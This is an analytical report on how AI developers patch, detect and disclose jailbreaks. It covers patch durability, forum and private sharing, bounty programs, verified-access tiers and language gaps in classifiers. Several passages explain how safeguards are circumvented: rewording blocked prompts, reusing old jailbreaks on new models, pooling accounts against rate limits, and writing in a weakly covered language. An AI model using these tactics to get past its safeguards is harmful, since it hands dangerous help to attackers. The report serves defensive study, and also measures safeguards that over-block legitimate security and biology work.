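The June version made almost no difference. After the November update, 71% of the prompts from larger families worked less than a tenth of the time. Prompts from the smaller families held up somewhat better, perhaps because OpenAI had seen fewer examples of them, and three still worked more than 80% of the time.

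The new safeguard seems to have detected the jailbreak prompts themselves. The November version refused even to do a simple sum when the question included a blocked jailbreak. It answered about 42% of the test questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, since some concerned subjects such as legal advice. Adding a blocked jailbreak therefore made an answer much less likely.

Light rewording undid much of the patch's effect. When the researchers used software to make small changes to the prompts, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to between 52% and 86%, depending on the method. The most effective method recovered almost three-quarters of what the best prompt had lost in the update. The average prompt recovered between 29% and 49% of its loss. Improving a blocked prompt usually took fewer than ten attempts, so one user could have restored it for a whole forum.

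Tensor Trust provides a second test, in which players repair their own defenses. Chen and colleagues recorded 12,531 cases in which a type of attack broke into an account for the first time. The owner returned within a week in only 27% of them. In the cases where the owner returned, 62% had changed their defense within a day and 78% within a week.

The researchers then compared how often similar attacks succeeded before and after the change. They subtracted the change in success rate against other players over the same periods, in case the attacks were becoming less effective everywhere. They repeated this with stricter and looser definitions of a similar attack.

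| Later attacks compared | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same text | −47.4 |
| Very similar text | −37.8 |
| Similar text (main definition) | −24.5 |
| Loosely similar text | −16.5 |

Even the same text often kept working after the defense changed, though its overall success rate fell from 86% to 36%. Some players may not have checked their repairs carefully. When owners both tested the attack on their own account and changed the defense, they tested first only 24% of the time.

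The main estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 36 points, because it is based on 203 break-ins at 123 accounts. The definitions match texts by how many short character sequences they share, so an attack that used the same idea in completely different words would count as unrelated. The table may therefore overstate how well these repairs covered a whole technique.

The ChatGPT and Tensor Trust figures measure different things, so their sizes are not comparable. But both repairs worked best on familiar wording, as did the patches that Peng and colleagues tested. A developer that tests a patch only on the reported prompts will probably overestimate how much of the jailbreak family it blocks.

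### How long patches last on newer models

Recent classifiers can block nearly all known jailbreaks and still fail against a new kind. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested a range of jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models, and ran the resulting conversations through Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Most kinds almost never got through. A few complicated ones got through more than half the time, but made the model about a third less capable. One newer kind got through 92% to 100% of the time and made the model less than 5% less capable. An average across all the jailbreaks would be a poor measure of the risk from a community that knew the newer one.

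Old jailbreaks can also work on newly released models. The security company 0DIN keeps a catalog of jailbreaks and offers a tool that tests models against them. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 of these worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which 0DIN had not finished testing when Anthropic suspended access. These are the company's own counts, and it benefits from showing that known jailbreaks still work.

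Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin may explain part of the drop to 11, because it can block variants the developer has never seen. A wide margin may therefore make a patch last longer but also cause more false positives.

Known jailbreaks still work well on some models. Maple and colleagues found that these jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on systems they labeled "accessible", although their benchmark included only a few such systems. One developer's patch doesn't protect another developer's model, so users whose prompt stops working on one model can try it on another.

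*DARWIN* (2026) simulates a longer contest, in which an automated attacker collects new strategies while a classifier keeps retraining against them. Once the attacker had 150 strategies, it succeeded 84% of the time against the 50-strategy classifier, the version from when the attacker had only 50. Continued retraining also reduced the success rate of unfamiliar attacks, from 54% against the 50-strategy classifier to 26% against the 200-strategy one. In a comparison where the attacker stopped developing new strategies, the classifier learned less, and the final success rate of unfamiliar attacks was 49%. The simulation does not model calendar time, so it cannot show how many months a patch would last against human users.

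A simple calculation can combine the speed of a patch with how long it lasts. Suppose each jailbreak works for an average of W days before a patch stops it, and users then need an average of F days to find a replacement. Over a long period, the share of the time in which a working jailbreak exists is

W / (W + F).

Users of criminal forums reported that most jailbreaks lasted between a few days and a week. Suppose each one lasts 7 days and users then need 3 days (an invented figure) to find a replacement. They would have a working jailbreak 70% of the time. Patching within a day would reduce this to 25%, a broader patch that took users 14 days to get around would reduce it to 33%, and doing both would reduce it to about 7%.

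The share depends only on the ratio of W to F. If a broader patch takes 3 days to build instead of 2, W is 50% longer, so the broader patch reduces the share only if users then need more than 50% longer to find a replacement. A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by releasing a narrow patch first and a broader one later.

Fast patching helps less against people who can find a replacement within hours. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. If a group needed only that long after every patch, it would have a working jailbreak 80% of the time, even if the developer always responded within a day. But this percentage doesn't account for how many people use each jailbreak, and one that lasts a day will usually reach fewer people than one that lasts a week.

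### Testing the patching process

A developer can test its patching process before needing it, but this is harder than testing a classifier because good safeguards leave testers with few jailbreaks to patch. A tester who does find a universal jailbreak could also get every test question answered before the next daily update. Someone planning serious harm would gain less in that time, because they can use only a few answers before they have to do other work.

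Clymer and colleagues propose a solution to each problem. To make the timing more realistic, the developer updates its safeguards after 24 hours or after a tester has gotten N answers, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers that would help a real attacker in one day (three in their example). To learn more from each rare jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different tester. The results show how much further people get when they start with a jailbreak that the developer is about to patch.

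The test could still overestimate how often the developer detects jailbreaks. The developer grades the testers' answers, so it knows when a jailbreak has worked. In normal use, it learns of one only if its classifiers flag a harmful answer, somebody posts the prompt publicly or a finder reports it. The developer could make the test more realistic by withholding the graders' results from the people who build the patches.

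Testing a patch with people who work separately can also overestimate how long it will last against a community that shares jailbreaks. Suppose ten testers would each take 20 hours on average to get around a new patch, with a constant chance of success per hour. The first success would come after two hours on average. On a forum, everyone else could then copy it, so a developer that relied on the 20-hour average would expect the patch to last ten times its actual duration. The developer could measure this effect by letting some testers exchange prompts.

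## Finding jailbreaks in public and private communities

A developer can patch a jailbreak only after learning that it exists. Sharing a jailbreak openly gives more people access to it, but also makes the developer likely to learn of it sooner. Earlier discovery does not always make up for the wider access.

Suppose a developer relies entirely on its own traffic and detects each use of a jailbreak with probability 0.001 (all numbers here are invented). It then detects the jailbreak after 1,000 uses on average, however many people have it. If each person uses it once a day, a private group of 20 takes 50 days to reach that total and a public group of 2,000 takes half a day. The developer finds the public jailbreak sooner only because people use it more often. If the patch takes another seven days and people keep using the jailbreak until then, the private group ends with about 1,140 uses and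 the public one with 15,000.

Posting a jailbreak publicly helps the developer if somebody reads the post, because the developer can then learn about the jailbreak without waiting for its own systems to detect it. This matters most for jailbreaks that the classifiers cannot detect at all, since the developer might otherwise never find them.

### Public posts, private servers and paid services

The table compares three ways of sharing. The entries on harm are judgments, since nobody has measured harm per user.

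| | Public post | Private server | Paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to thousands of people within days | Usually limited to members | The operator's customers |
| Time to detection | Hours or days, if the developer watches the site | Weeks or months, unless a member reports or leaks it | Long, if the operator's accounts look ordinary |
| Likely harm per user | Low on average, since many users are only curious | Probably higher, since members are more practiced | Mixed, since customers have paid but many barely use the service |

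In the Tensor Trust game, the most active attackers did most of the copying, so a private group of committed members would probably use a good prompt more than the same number of casual readers would.

A server that requires an invitation isn't necessarily secret. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator runs a Discord community of more than 20,000 members, who develop new methods together. An AI developer could probably join it. Secrets are also harder to keep in large groups. If each member had a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking a prompt on any given day, the prompt would stay secret for about a day on average in a server of 20,000 and about 200 days in a group of 100.

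Some paid services begin as public posts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking forum user. On March 31, the user posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude. By June 21, they were advertising an automated hacking tool built on those jailbreaks, so anyone reading the forum had 82 days' warning. The account data would have been less useful, because the user said they had bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram for $4.

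### When a small hidden group does more harm

A hidden jailbreak can do more harm than a public one simply by lasting longer. Suppose 3,000 people copy a public jailbreak. The developer notices it after one day and takes another three to patch it, so people have it for a total of 3,000 × 4 = 12,000 user-days. A private group of 100 has a different jailbreak, which works for 150 days before a routine model update happens to block it. That comes to 15,000 user-days. If every user does the same harm per day, the hidden group does 25% more in total. (These numbers are also invented.)

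The gap is much wider for harm that takes a long time. If a project needs 30 days of help from the model, nobody can finish it in the four days that the public jailbreak works, although people keep the answers they got. A member of the hidden group has time to finish five such projects. But if a single answer is enough to cause harm, the public jailbreak is much worse, because it gives 3,000 people the chance to get that answer.

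If a member of the hidden group becomes uneasy and posts the prompt publicly on day 20, the developer blocks it on day 24. By then the hidden group has had it for 2,400 user-days and the public for 12,000. The total of 14,400 is slightly better than the 15,000 that would have accumulated if the member had stayed silent. After day 26, posting would increase the total.

If the member instead reports the jailbreak privately to the developer, the patch arrives on day 23 and the total is only 2,300 user-days. A private report gives the developer the early warning without exposing anyone else. Private reporting works only if the member can find somebody to report to and the developer acts on the report.

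### What each detection channel misses

The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues trains its patches on jailbreaks from its output classifiers, internet reports and submissions to a bounty program. It also buys some jailbreaks from black markets. Real developers use outside testers as well. Each channel makes some kinds of jailbreak much easier to find than others.

Traffic monitoring can cover private groups, because every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's systems. But the developer still has to recognize the jailbreak. A jailbreak may cause a classifier to record the conversation as harmless, and the active monitoring described earlier covers only universal jailbreaks.

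Monitoring can also be unintentionally biased toward large communities. Sangfor's staff review a new set of suspicious conversations only once it contains at least 30. If a private community used a jailbreak 20 times a day and the software flagged 1% of those uses, it would flag the first after about five days but the thirtieth only after about 150. A community that used the jailbreak 2,000 times a day would reach the threshold in a day and a half. A lower threshold for conversations about the most dangerous subjects would reduce this bias but give staff more false alarms to read.

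Staff who watch forums can learn of a jailbreak before many people use it. They mostly see prompts that people are willing to post, which tend to be universal and easy to copy. Many of the prompts they see no longer work. They miss people who keep a working jailbreak to themselves, who may have the most serious plans for it.

A developer that sets its priorities from forums alone will therefore underestimate private sharing. Suppose there are 50 public jailbreaks and 50 private ones, and the developer finds 90% of the public ones but only 4% of the private ones. It then knows of 45 public jailbreaks and 2 private ones, so private jailbreaks appear to be about 4% of the total when they are half of it. Training patches on this sample would also teach the classifier mostly the wording that public posters use.

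Comparing two channels gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones they catch again. If forum watching finds 40 jailbreak families, traffic monitoring finds 30, and 12 families appear in both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The developer knows of 58 families, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two channels find jailbreaks independently, but both find popular jailbreaks more easily. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the developer should treat 42 as a minimum.

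### Paying for jailbreaks

Bounty programs pay people to report jailbreaks that they might otherwise keep, post or sell. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biology questions. OpenAI has since turned this into an ongoing private program and raised the reward to $50,000.

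These bounties are open to a limited set of people and mainly reward universal jailbreaks. Participants must be on OpenAI's list of trusted testers or apply successfully. OpenAI may choose to give a smaller award for a narrow jailbreak. In the original program, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full reward, so someone who found another had less reason to report it. But the developer could learn a good deal about the discovery probability, p, from several independent finds.

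Public bounty programs can reach more people but also exclude more jailbreaks. OpenAI's public safety bounty rules out jailbreaks with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as those that only make a model use rude language. This saves staff from grading thousands of trivial reports, but they might never see a prompt that unlocks more than its finder realizes.

Outside testers find weaknesses that users have not yet found or have not disclosed. Governments can provide some of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But the weaknesses testers find may not be the ones a particular community is using. If a tester builds a new jailbreak in two days, the developer still doesn't know whether members of a private server have had a different one for months.

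By buying jailbreaks, a developer can reach sellers who would never apply to a bounty program. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy only jailbreaks a novice could afford, which means paying less than $30,000. The people this safety case is concerned with could not buy more expensive jailbreaks.

The rule works less well when a seller can sell the same jailbreak many times. A $50,000 bounty is more than any one novice could pay, but 600 customers paying $99 a month, the price of the top plan at the jailbreak service Kriminal, would bring in $59,400 every month. Groups can also pool their money. The developer would need to consider a seller's total earnings as well as what each customer pays.

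A developer could also subscribe to a paid service, send it a distinctive harmless message, and search its own traffic for that message. If the message turned up, the developer would have found one of the operator's accounts and could read the prompt that came with it.

Paying for jailbreaks also encourages people to look for more of them. This is probably acceptable when jailbreaks are hard to find. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 or more in effort, a $50,000 reward will not produce hundreds of them. But FAR.AI found one for Grok 4.5 for $24. A developer that paid thousands of dollars for jailbreaks that cheap to find would spend its whole budget on a problem it could reduce more cheaply by improving its safeguards.

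### The dispute over reporting

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who want to report a jailbreak often can't. In August 2026, they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. Google's alternative is to mark a response as unsafe in the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they received no acknowledgment and found nowhere to describe how the jailbreak worked.

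According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google holds that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because fixing these flaws "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The evidence on patches partly supports both sides, since a single report can lead to a quick repair but doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

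The bounty programs at OpenAI and Anthropic have a different problem, which is confidentiality. OpenAI's agreement requires participants to keep all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic's bounty program on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy before a fix protects the public, but they object to indefinite secrecy. They also say it is unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

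Developers also grade the severity of jailbreak reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. They have a reason to grade low, since a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave's organization tests models for many developers before release, and according to the article, those developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are. Testers have the opposite incentive, because a severe finding makes their work look more valuable. An outside grader would help correct for both incentives.

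Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Their evidence is indirect. It consists of a 2024 warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's support in 2026, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability. Understaffed safety teams could explain the ignored reports equally well.

Anthropic lets security researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this program is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. However, the program does not pay, so finders who mainly want money have more reason to sell on a black market.

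Some people who find jailbreaks publish them when private reports fail. According to Infobae, citing Time magazine, Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny claimed on X to have jailbroken it within about a day, so Anthropic had no more notice of the claim than anyone else on X. Publishing jailbreaks has also become a way to gain followers, so better reporting channels would not persuade everyone to report privately.

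### Two attempts at coordinated disclosure

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually report it privately and agree to wait a limited time before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has arranged such disclosures since 1988, contacting every company whose products have the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would grade reports, warn all affected developers at once, and pay finders from a fund that developers share.

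In early 2025, the CERT Coordination Center coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that two people had reported. One affected services from eight companies and the other affected services from seven. Almost the same wording worked on all of them, which is direct evidence that a jailbreak can carry over between companies. According to the center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it told five of the companies on March 6 and published on April 25, which gave them 50 days' notice, while Meta got 38 days and X only 17.

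According to the notice, various companies changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But of the seven companies it lists individually, only DeepSeek had provided a statement. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and the notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the two jailbreaks. A clearinghouse can make sure that companies receive a warning, but it can't make them reply or show that their fixes work. The center rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so companies might respond more fully to a dangerous one.

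In July 2026 the security company Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and contacted it again about a week later. Ghosh reports in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that Moonshot told the BBC it was reviewing the findings internally and discussing them with Mindgard, and that it welcomed outside testing. Mindgard had not established whether the models' information about weapons would work.

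Even a prompt reply might have come too late for some users, because Kimi is an open-weight model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's release date as July 16, with its weights due by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email. Reports on an open-weight model are most useful if they arrive before the developer publishes the weights, which in K3's case gave outsiders at most 11 days with the released model.

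### Describing a technique without its full text

A published jailbreak prompt can help both defenders and attackers, as the attack histories in Tensor Trust did. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that security tools could describe an attack's technique without showing its full text. They present this as a hypothesis because every player in the game could see the full text.

Others already describe jailbreaks publicly without releasing the prompts. Maple and colleagues publish their benchmark's jailbreak categories and results but withhold the prompts, templates and code. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can apply to see the evidence. The CERT Coordination Center's notice describes its two jailbreaks only in general terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders describe their work at a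 high level after a fix.

Giving people a description instead of the prompt itself would have ruled out the exact copies behind almost a quarter of successful hijacks in Tensor Trust. But some of the players who used a text similar to one they had received might have managed with a description. The heaviest copiers were also the most active attackers, who are probably best able to rebuild a prompt from an outline, so this measure would probably do more to stop novices than experts.

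Publishing only a description of a jailbreak could make repairs worse. Developers need examples to check that a repair works, so they should receive the full text privately even if the public doesn't. Researchers could test the effect of withholding the text in a game like Tensor Trust by randomly assigning players to see either full texts or descriptions, then comparing how often each group reused the attacks and how well it repaired its defenses.

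### Whether patching pushes sharing into private

If developers quickly patch whatever appears in public, people who want to keep a jailbreak working have a reason to hide it. Some Discord users gave this reason in 2023 when they asked others not to post prompts elsewhere. People who publish for attention have less reason to hide their jailbreaks, since they get the credit before a patch arrives.

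The forum user whom Cato Networks followed went from posting free tutorials to offering a commercial product in under three months. The user advertised the product to the same forum audience, so the change is weak evidence of a move toward private sharing. There is also no evidence that a patch prompted the change, and the chance to make money is enough to explain it.

Patching could still be worthwhile even if it drove all jailbreak sharing into private communities. In the earlier example, a public jailbreak with 3,000 users caused 12,000 user-days of exposure before the developer patched it after four days. Without a patch, it might have lasted 42 days, the average life of a small jailbreak family in 2023, and caused 126,000. If patching drove every such jailbreak into a hidden group of 100 users for 150 days, each would cause 15,000 user-days of exposure, still far below 126,000.

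The developer might, however, gain nothing by making a fast patch slightly faster. Cutting the public jailbreak's life from five days to four saves 3,000 user-days. But if the extra speed persuaded its finder to keep the next jailbreak private, that one would lead to 15,000 user-days instead of 12,000, cancelling the saving. The comparison also assumes that hidden users do no more harm per day than public ones. If they did ten times as much, the hidden jailbreak would be worse than the unpatched public one.

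Nobody seems to have measured how often this displacement happens. A developer could look for it by recording where it first sees each new jailbreak family. If, after a series of fast patches, more families turned up in its traffic without appearing on a forum, people might be sharing more in private. Better traffic monitoring would produce the same pattern, so the developer would need to run its current detection software on older traffic before drawing that conclusion.

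## Stricter safeguards for some users and not others

A developer that finds a jailbreak in one community could tighten its safeguards for that community alone. It could instead keep strict safeguards by default and relax them for people whose identity and work it has checked, as the largest published schemes do. Either approach spares some harmless users the stricter safeguards, but both become weaker when people share prompts, accounts or answers.

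### What can differ between users

Everyone who uses a model normally gets the same weights, the numbers set during training, and so the same refusal training. A separate version for one group would need its own training, testing and patches. OpenAI took on that extra work in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 for verified defenders. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* quotes the company's description of the variant as trained to be "cyber-permissive."

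Anthropic usually changes the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still one model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. A weaker model answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, so two people who type the same words can get answers from different models.

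These settings can have a large effect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. With the settings for ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With those for verified defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With those for approved penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

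A stricter threshold for one group works only if its members cannot easily use an account outside the group. As a hypothetical example, suppose a private server has 50 members and each has a 5% chance of having a second account that the developer has not linked to the server. There is a 92% chance that at least one member can still use the normal settings and pass the answers to everyone else.

### Fable 5's four categories of use

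After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. The list divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block for now |
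| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known vulnerabilities, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

The high-risk category contains much of what security professionals do every day. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check who sent them or whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic therefore planned to block this work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

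Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practice evading detection and moving data out of a network, but Anthropic blocks both because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every request to isolate a toxin would also block this kind of research.

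The wide safety margin partly makes up for not knowing who the user is. It mostly blocks low-risk requests and some benign ones, so much of the disruption falls on people with ordinary technical jobs. For a verified user, the developer can move the boundary closer to the dangerous requests. But a minor jailbreak that would unlock only requests within the margin on an ordinary account could then unlock harmful ones. Verified accounts therefore need closer monitoring, even though their holders are less likely to misuse them.

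### What the published figures show about false positives

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests, and averages over people who never mention biology or security. In a hypothetical case where 8% of sessions concerned those subjects and 4% of all sessions triggered a safeguard, half of the sessions on those subjects would be interrupted if all the triggers occurred in them.

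Some users noticed. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The announcement also describes the drop as 60% fewer false positives. The two descriptions would match if nearly all the old blocks had been mistakes, but allowing a previously forbidden task can also reduce blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

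Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it again chose a wide margin and that the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 60% in cyber blocks and 40% in biology blocks with Fable 5.2. If this cyber reduction and the earlier one applied to the same traffic, about 16% of the original cyber blocks would remain. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

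None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, overall or for any group of users. A developer needs that share for each group to judge whether a restriction is fair.

### Trusted access and what verified users pass on

Anthropic introduced the controls it had been waiting for on October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged two earlier schemes into one with three levels of access:

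- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analyzing malware. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. It is for organizations only, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

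Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden at every level. According to Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply a business registration number and confirm they have certain security controls. Biologists have a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

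OpenAI began with wider access than Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview was available to only about 40 organizations in April 2026. That month, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding levels to its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber. The program is now called Daybreak Access, and its levels include Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. When approving users, OpenAI considers their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users of its Codex app can turn on reduced refusals for a particular request instead of using the looser settings for everything.

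Verification can fail if someone steals or borrows an approved account. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's program have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. At Anthropic, the keys that software uses to connect to Defense Access must expire within seven days, and the company will stop allowing these keys on December 15. A seven-day key stolen at a random time in its life will work for another three and a half days on average.

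These measures don't stop a real, verified user from passing on answers. Anthropic tries to limit this by restricting what approved companies may offer their customers. A security firm may apply to use Claude on a customer's behalf if its own staff run the model and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Such a product would let unverified people use a verified account, much as Kriminal's customers used its operators' accounts.

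A leaked answer is less dangerous than a leaked account, because anyone with the account can ask follow-up questions. But anyone can copy a leaked answer, and revoking the user's access does not stop it from spreading. If a verified tester publishes a working exploit, the developer's classifiers can no longer block it.

The number of leaks also grows with the program. Suppose, for illustration, that each verified person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access or a dangerous answer. Forty organizations with 75 users each would produce a leak about once every three years, and a thousand such organizations would produce seven or eight a year. That may be worth accepting, since the extra members are mostly defenders who need the tools, but a developer should expect some leaks and plan its monitoring for them. Anthropic requires data retention for most members partly for this reason.

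### Bans, identity checks and rate limits

Bans mostly punish people who search for jailbreaks, because searching involves many failed attempts. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, warns the user, and finally bans the account. Identity checks make it hard for the user to open another one.

The developer estimates how long each ban would delay an attacker by having a separate red team look for ways around these checks. Members of the main red team keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned.

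Account bans delay the person who finds a jailbreak, but people who copy it may never trigger a ban. As an invented example, suppose a developer bans an account after ten flagged requests, and someone makes 100 flagged attempts before finding a jailbreak that the classifiers miss 95% of the time. The finder loses ten accounts, and if replacing each one takes two days, the bans add 20 days to the search. Someone who copies the jailbreak and sends 30 requests would trigger 1.5 flags on average and almost certainly keep the account.

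Banning the finder also leaves the prompt in use on other accounts. A developer can do better by searching its records for the prompt and its variants, then patching the jailbreak and reviewing the accounts that used it. Anthropic keeps traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, with exceptions for some business customers. That is long enough to trace most of a prompt's recent sharing, but not its early history if a private group has used it for months.

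Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but they do less to stop users from sharing jailbreaks, because two people can pass every check honestly and still exchange a prompt. Checks also do little to stop a verified person from renting out access, although the developer then knows whom to hold responsible.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given period, slow down long projects and automated attacks that need many requests. But a group can combine its members' limits. If each account can send 20 requests a day, 100 people who share a jailbreak can send 2,000. Rate limits constrain resellers more, because many customers depend on a few accounts, but resellers may need only a few more accounts to keep operating. If the 18,400 messages that Kriminal claimed were spread over 60 days (a period assumed for illustration), they averaged about 307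 a day, and the operators would have needed only four accounts under a daily limit of 100 requests each.

Developers can also base restrictions on the age of an account. Companies that train their own models on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed a feature that some of these companies had exploited, but at first only for new accounts on its developer platform. This spared existing customers some disruption while making new accounts less useful to distillers. It could also make old accounts more valuable to buy, so Anthropic's plan to extend the change to everyone with future models makes sense.

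When bans are automatic, a stricter threshold can cause many more wrongful bans. Suppose a developer bans any account with three flags in a month, and a user sends 200 harmless requests in that month. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the user has about a 0.1% chance of losing the account. If the developer sets a lower threshold for that user's group and the false-positive rate rises to 1%, the chance rises to 32%. Ten times as many mistakes therefore lead to almost 300 times as many wrongful bans. This calculation assumes that mistakes occur at random, but in practice they would fall more heavily on people who often write about security or biology, so a person should review such bans before they take effect.

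### When safeguards are weaker in one language

A classifier may work less well in a language for which it has few training examples. The effect on safety is easy to underestimate, because people who don't speak the language can use translation software to write requests and read the answers. Once a forum member reports that a model's refusals are weak in a particular language, readers may need only that fact to exploit the weakness, and it is much shorter than most jailbreak prompts. The weakness may also apply to many subjects at once, like a universal jailbreak.

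A simplified model shows the choice this gives a developer. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score, and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average 0 in both languages, while harmful ones average 4 in language A and only 3 in language B, where the classifier is less accurate. (All these numbers are invented.)

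| Language and threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Language A, threshold 2.36 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Language B, same threshold | 74% | 0.9% |
| Language B, threshold 1.36 | 95% | 8.8% |

If the developer uses one threshold for both languages, the classifier misses 26% of harmful requests in language B, compared with 5% in language A. An overall average can hide this gap. If only 1% of harmful requests are in language B, the classifier misses 5.2% of the total, close to the rate for language A alone. But once people who want harmful answers learn about the gap, they can write in language B, whatever language they normally speak, and the classifier would then miss 26% of their requests.

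Lowering the threshold for language B closes the gap, but blocks more than nine times as many harmless requests. Most of those requests come from native speakers, who did not cause the problem and may not be able to ask in another language. The developer should at least base the lower threshold on the language of the request, not the user's nationality or location. A rule based on location would restrict native speakers even when they write in English, and would miss people elsewhere who use translation software.

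Improving the classifier in language B would avoid this trade-off. If harmful requests in language B also averaged a score of 4, the original threshold would work equally well in both languages. The developer could do this by translating the training examples for each patch. Sangfor's patching system generates about 4,000 examples for each threat, so covering 20 languages would take 80,000, and native speakers would need to check at least a sample. Translating every request into English before classifying it would need less training data but would slow the service and could lose some of the meaning.

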